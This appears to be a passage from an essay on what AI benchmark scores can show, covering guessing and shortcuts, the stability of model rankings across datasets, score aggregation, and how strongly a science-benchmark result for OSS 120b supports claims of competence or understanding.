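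In one model of test performance, the probability of a correct answer is 1 − *s* if the test-taker has every skill the item requires, and *g* otherwise. Here *s* is the chance of a slip, and *g* is the chance of getting the item right without all the required skills, by a guess or a shortcut. For example, "What is 3 + 4 − 1?" requires addition and subtraction. If *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.25, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the test-taker has both skills by 0.9 / 0.25, or 3.6.

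Now suppose a shortcut raises *g* to 0.8. A correct answer then multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.13. Ten independent correct answers would multiply them by about 3, compared with about 366,000 when *g* is 0.25. Partial-input baselines are valuable because they help estimate *g*, which a high score alone can't reveal.

Jo and Wilson tested seven open-weight models on eight tasks, using several wordings of each, and analysed the results under four theories. The model rankings from average accuracy and item response theory mostly agreed. But one model that was equally accurate on two tasks got a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions.

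The theories' estimates of social reasoning differed more. Jo and Wilson had assumed that recommending films requires it, so under one theory, poor film recommendations lowered a model's estimated social reasoning. Another theory included world knowledge as a separate skill and attributed some of the failures to it, so its estimates of social reasoning from the same answers were markedly higher.

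Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers state what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they have allowed for, and whether their conclusions hold under other plausible theories. With the card, readers would have known about the problem with social reasoning, but not which estimate to believe. To determine that, researchers would need to test the models' knowledge of films separately.

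### The case for ranking models

Many engineers would say that these requirements are too strict for a benchmark. They need to know which of two designs works better, and they can learn that from a test even if nobody can name the capability it measures. If a wrong reference answer lowers every model's score by one point, their ranking doesn't change. A simple shared score also lets thousands of researchers compare ideas quickly and with few resources.

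The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has developed the fullest version of this view. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) starts with the objections that benchmarks encourage narrow research and gaming, and that their scores can give "a skewed picture of model capabilities". In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt agrees with all of these objections, then asks why benchmarks have nevertheless driven so much progress.

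Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than scores do. His evidence comes mainly from image recognition. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs and trucks, yet popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy, by contrast, often changes even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

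Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites further evidence from Recht and colleagues (2019), who collected a new test set for ImageNet in the same way as the original. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. The original test set was therefore useful for choosing between models, even though it overstated how often they would be right on new images.

This argument is strong, and history supports it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, traces the deep learning revolution to a neural network's victory on ImageNet in 2012. GLUE's evidence for pretraining is a similar case from language research. Iranmanesh (2026) adds that benchmarks let researchers measure what systems do without first settling what intelligence is.

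But Hardt doesn't think the argument transfers easily to language models, partly because they train on different and often undisclosed data. A weaker model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt tells *Quanta* that benchmarks were "the mistake that made machine learning", and the magazine reports that he considers them fundamentally broken, though fixable. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific examples before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer, but outsiders can't always do it with commercial models.

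A ranking over many tasks also depends on how the benchmark combines the results. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join. They come last on the tasks A won but finish between B and A on the third, where A falls to fourth. A's average becomes 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B now leads although neither model has changed. GLUE avoids such reversals by averaging scores instead of ranks, but its ranking still depends on how it weights the tasks.

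The evidence from language benchmarks is also mixed. Rankings held up well in Balepur and Rudinger's study of multiple-choice questions, but not in Sun and colleagues' study of compositional generalisation. Engineers who use a language benchmark to rank models therefore need evidence that its ranking holds elsewhere, just as capability claims need evidence.

### What the score is for

Koyejo thinks that critics and defenders of benchmarks are mostly arguing about different uses of the same number. Developers use a benchmark as a compass, to check whether their models are improving. A buyer or regulator needs a certificate that a system is good enough for a particular purpose. Inflated scores can still work as a compass if better models score higher, but a certificate requires the score itself to show whether the system is good enough.

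Hardy and colleagues (2025), whom Koyejo cites, interviewed people who had used or considered using benchmarks. All of them used scores to compare models. Academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, but people in product development and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions.

The consequences of a mistake also depend on who relies on the benchmark. A developer who trusts a misleading score may waste a training run. If a regulator approves an unsafe system because of such a score, the harm falls on people who had no part in choosing the test. A company can try a system on its own staff first, but a regulator often has to decide from the evidence submitted.

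Hardt and the critics therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, and Hardt concedes that scores can misrepresent capabilities. The problem arises when a laboratory turns an internal comparison into a public statement about what a model understands, without new evidence.

I don't think the distinction lets developers avoid capabilities altogether, though. A team that picks a training method because it raises a "reasoning" score usually wants better reasoning and, as the SWE-bench experiments suggest, may not get it. Jo and Wilson argue that even a quick engineering test involves assumptions about which differences between models matter. Iranmanesh warns that when a field relies on one way of selecting systems, people easily overlook what it doesn't measure, because everything else seems to work.

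### One result stated as three claims

The same score can support claims of very different strength. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, criticises treating a reported 87% on GPQA as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning", because the benchmark has only 448 multiple-choice questions in three fields. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, make a more cautious claim about their benchmark's scores, which they say reflect observed performance and not underlying competence.

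Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions to match the Next Generation Science Standards, which many American schools use. The high-school part has 1,150 items, and the open-weight model OSS 120b scored 98% on its first attempt. The table lists three ways to state this result as a claim. Each claim needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for the claims above it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
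| OSS 120b scored 98% on these items | Correct reference answers, accurate marking, and a record of the prompt and settings |
| OSS 120b is good at answering written questions about high-school science | Items that represent the curriculum, a margin of error, checks for contamination, and similar results on reworded and independently written questions |
| OSS 120b understands high-school science | A definition of understanding, tests of each part of it, experiments that rule out shortcuts, and the expected pattern of correlations with other abilities |

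Even the claim about these items has weaknesses. A single language model marked the answers and could give half marks on two of the three kinds of question, so 98% is the average mark, not the share of items answered correctly. OSS 120b was also one of three models that had checked the items beforehand, and Schroeder and colleagues dropped 44 high-school items on which the three disagreed. If they had kept those items and OSS 120b had got no marks on them, its score would have been about 94%. The next four models scored between 96% and 98%, so dropping the items could have affected the ranking, though those models might have failed some of them too.

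For the claim about written questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points, but this reflects uncertainty about similar questions written by Claude, not about questions that teachers or pupils would ask. One author, who had taught science for ten years, reviewed 240 items from the middle-school and high-school parts and found that not all of them matched the standards well. The standards also include scientific practices, which short written answers can only partly test.

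Schroeder and colleagues wonder whether the benchmark is too easy. On each of the 31 high-school recall questions about engineering design, for example, at least 95% of the models' answers were correct. Whether this is a fault depends on the benchmark's purpose. Such questions are little help in ranking these models, but if the curriculum is easy for them, a representative test should be easy too. Replacing the questions with harder ones would make the benchmark better at ranking the models, but could make it a worse measure of how well they know the curriculum.

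The claim about understanding has the least support, yet Schroeder and colleagues come close to making it. Their title uses the word "understanding", and they conclude that a model needn't be large to be "capable of understanding secondary science topics". To defend that claim, they would first have to say what understanding includes. For photosynthesis, it might include explaining why plants need light, predicting what happens to a plant in a sealed jar, and spotting a flaw in an experiment. They could then test each of these in unfamiliar forms and check whether the scores agreed more closely with scores on other science tests than with scores on, say, history tests in the same format.

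A school choosing a tutoring system needs to know whether the model identifies a pupil's mistake and explains it well, but it may not need to settle whether the model understands science. Giving such feedback is a different task from answering the question correctly, and Schroeder and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure it.
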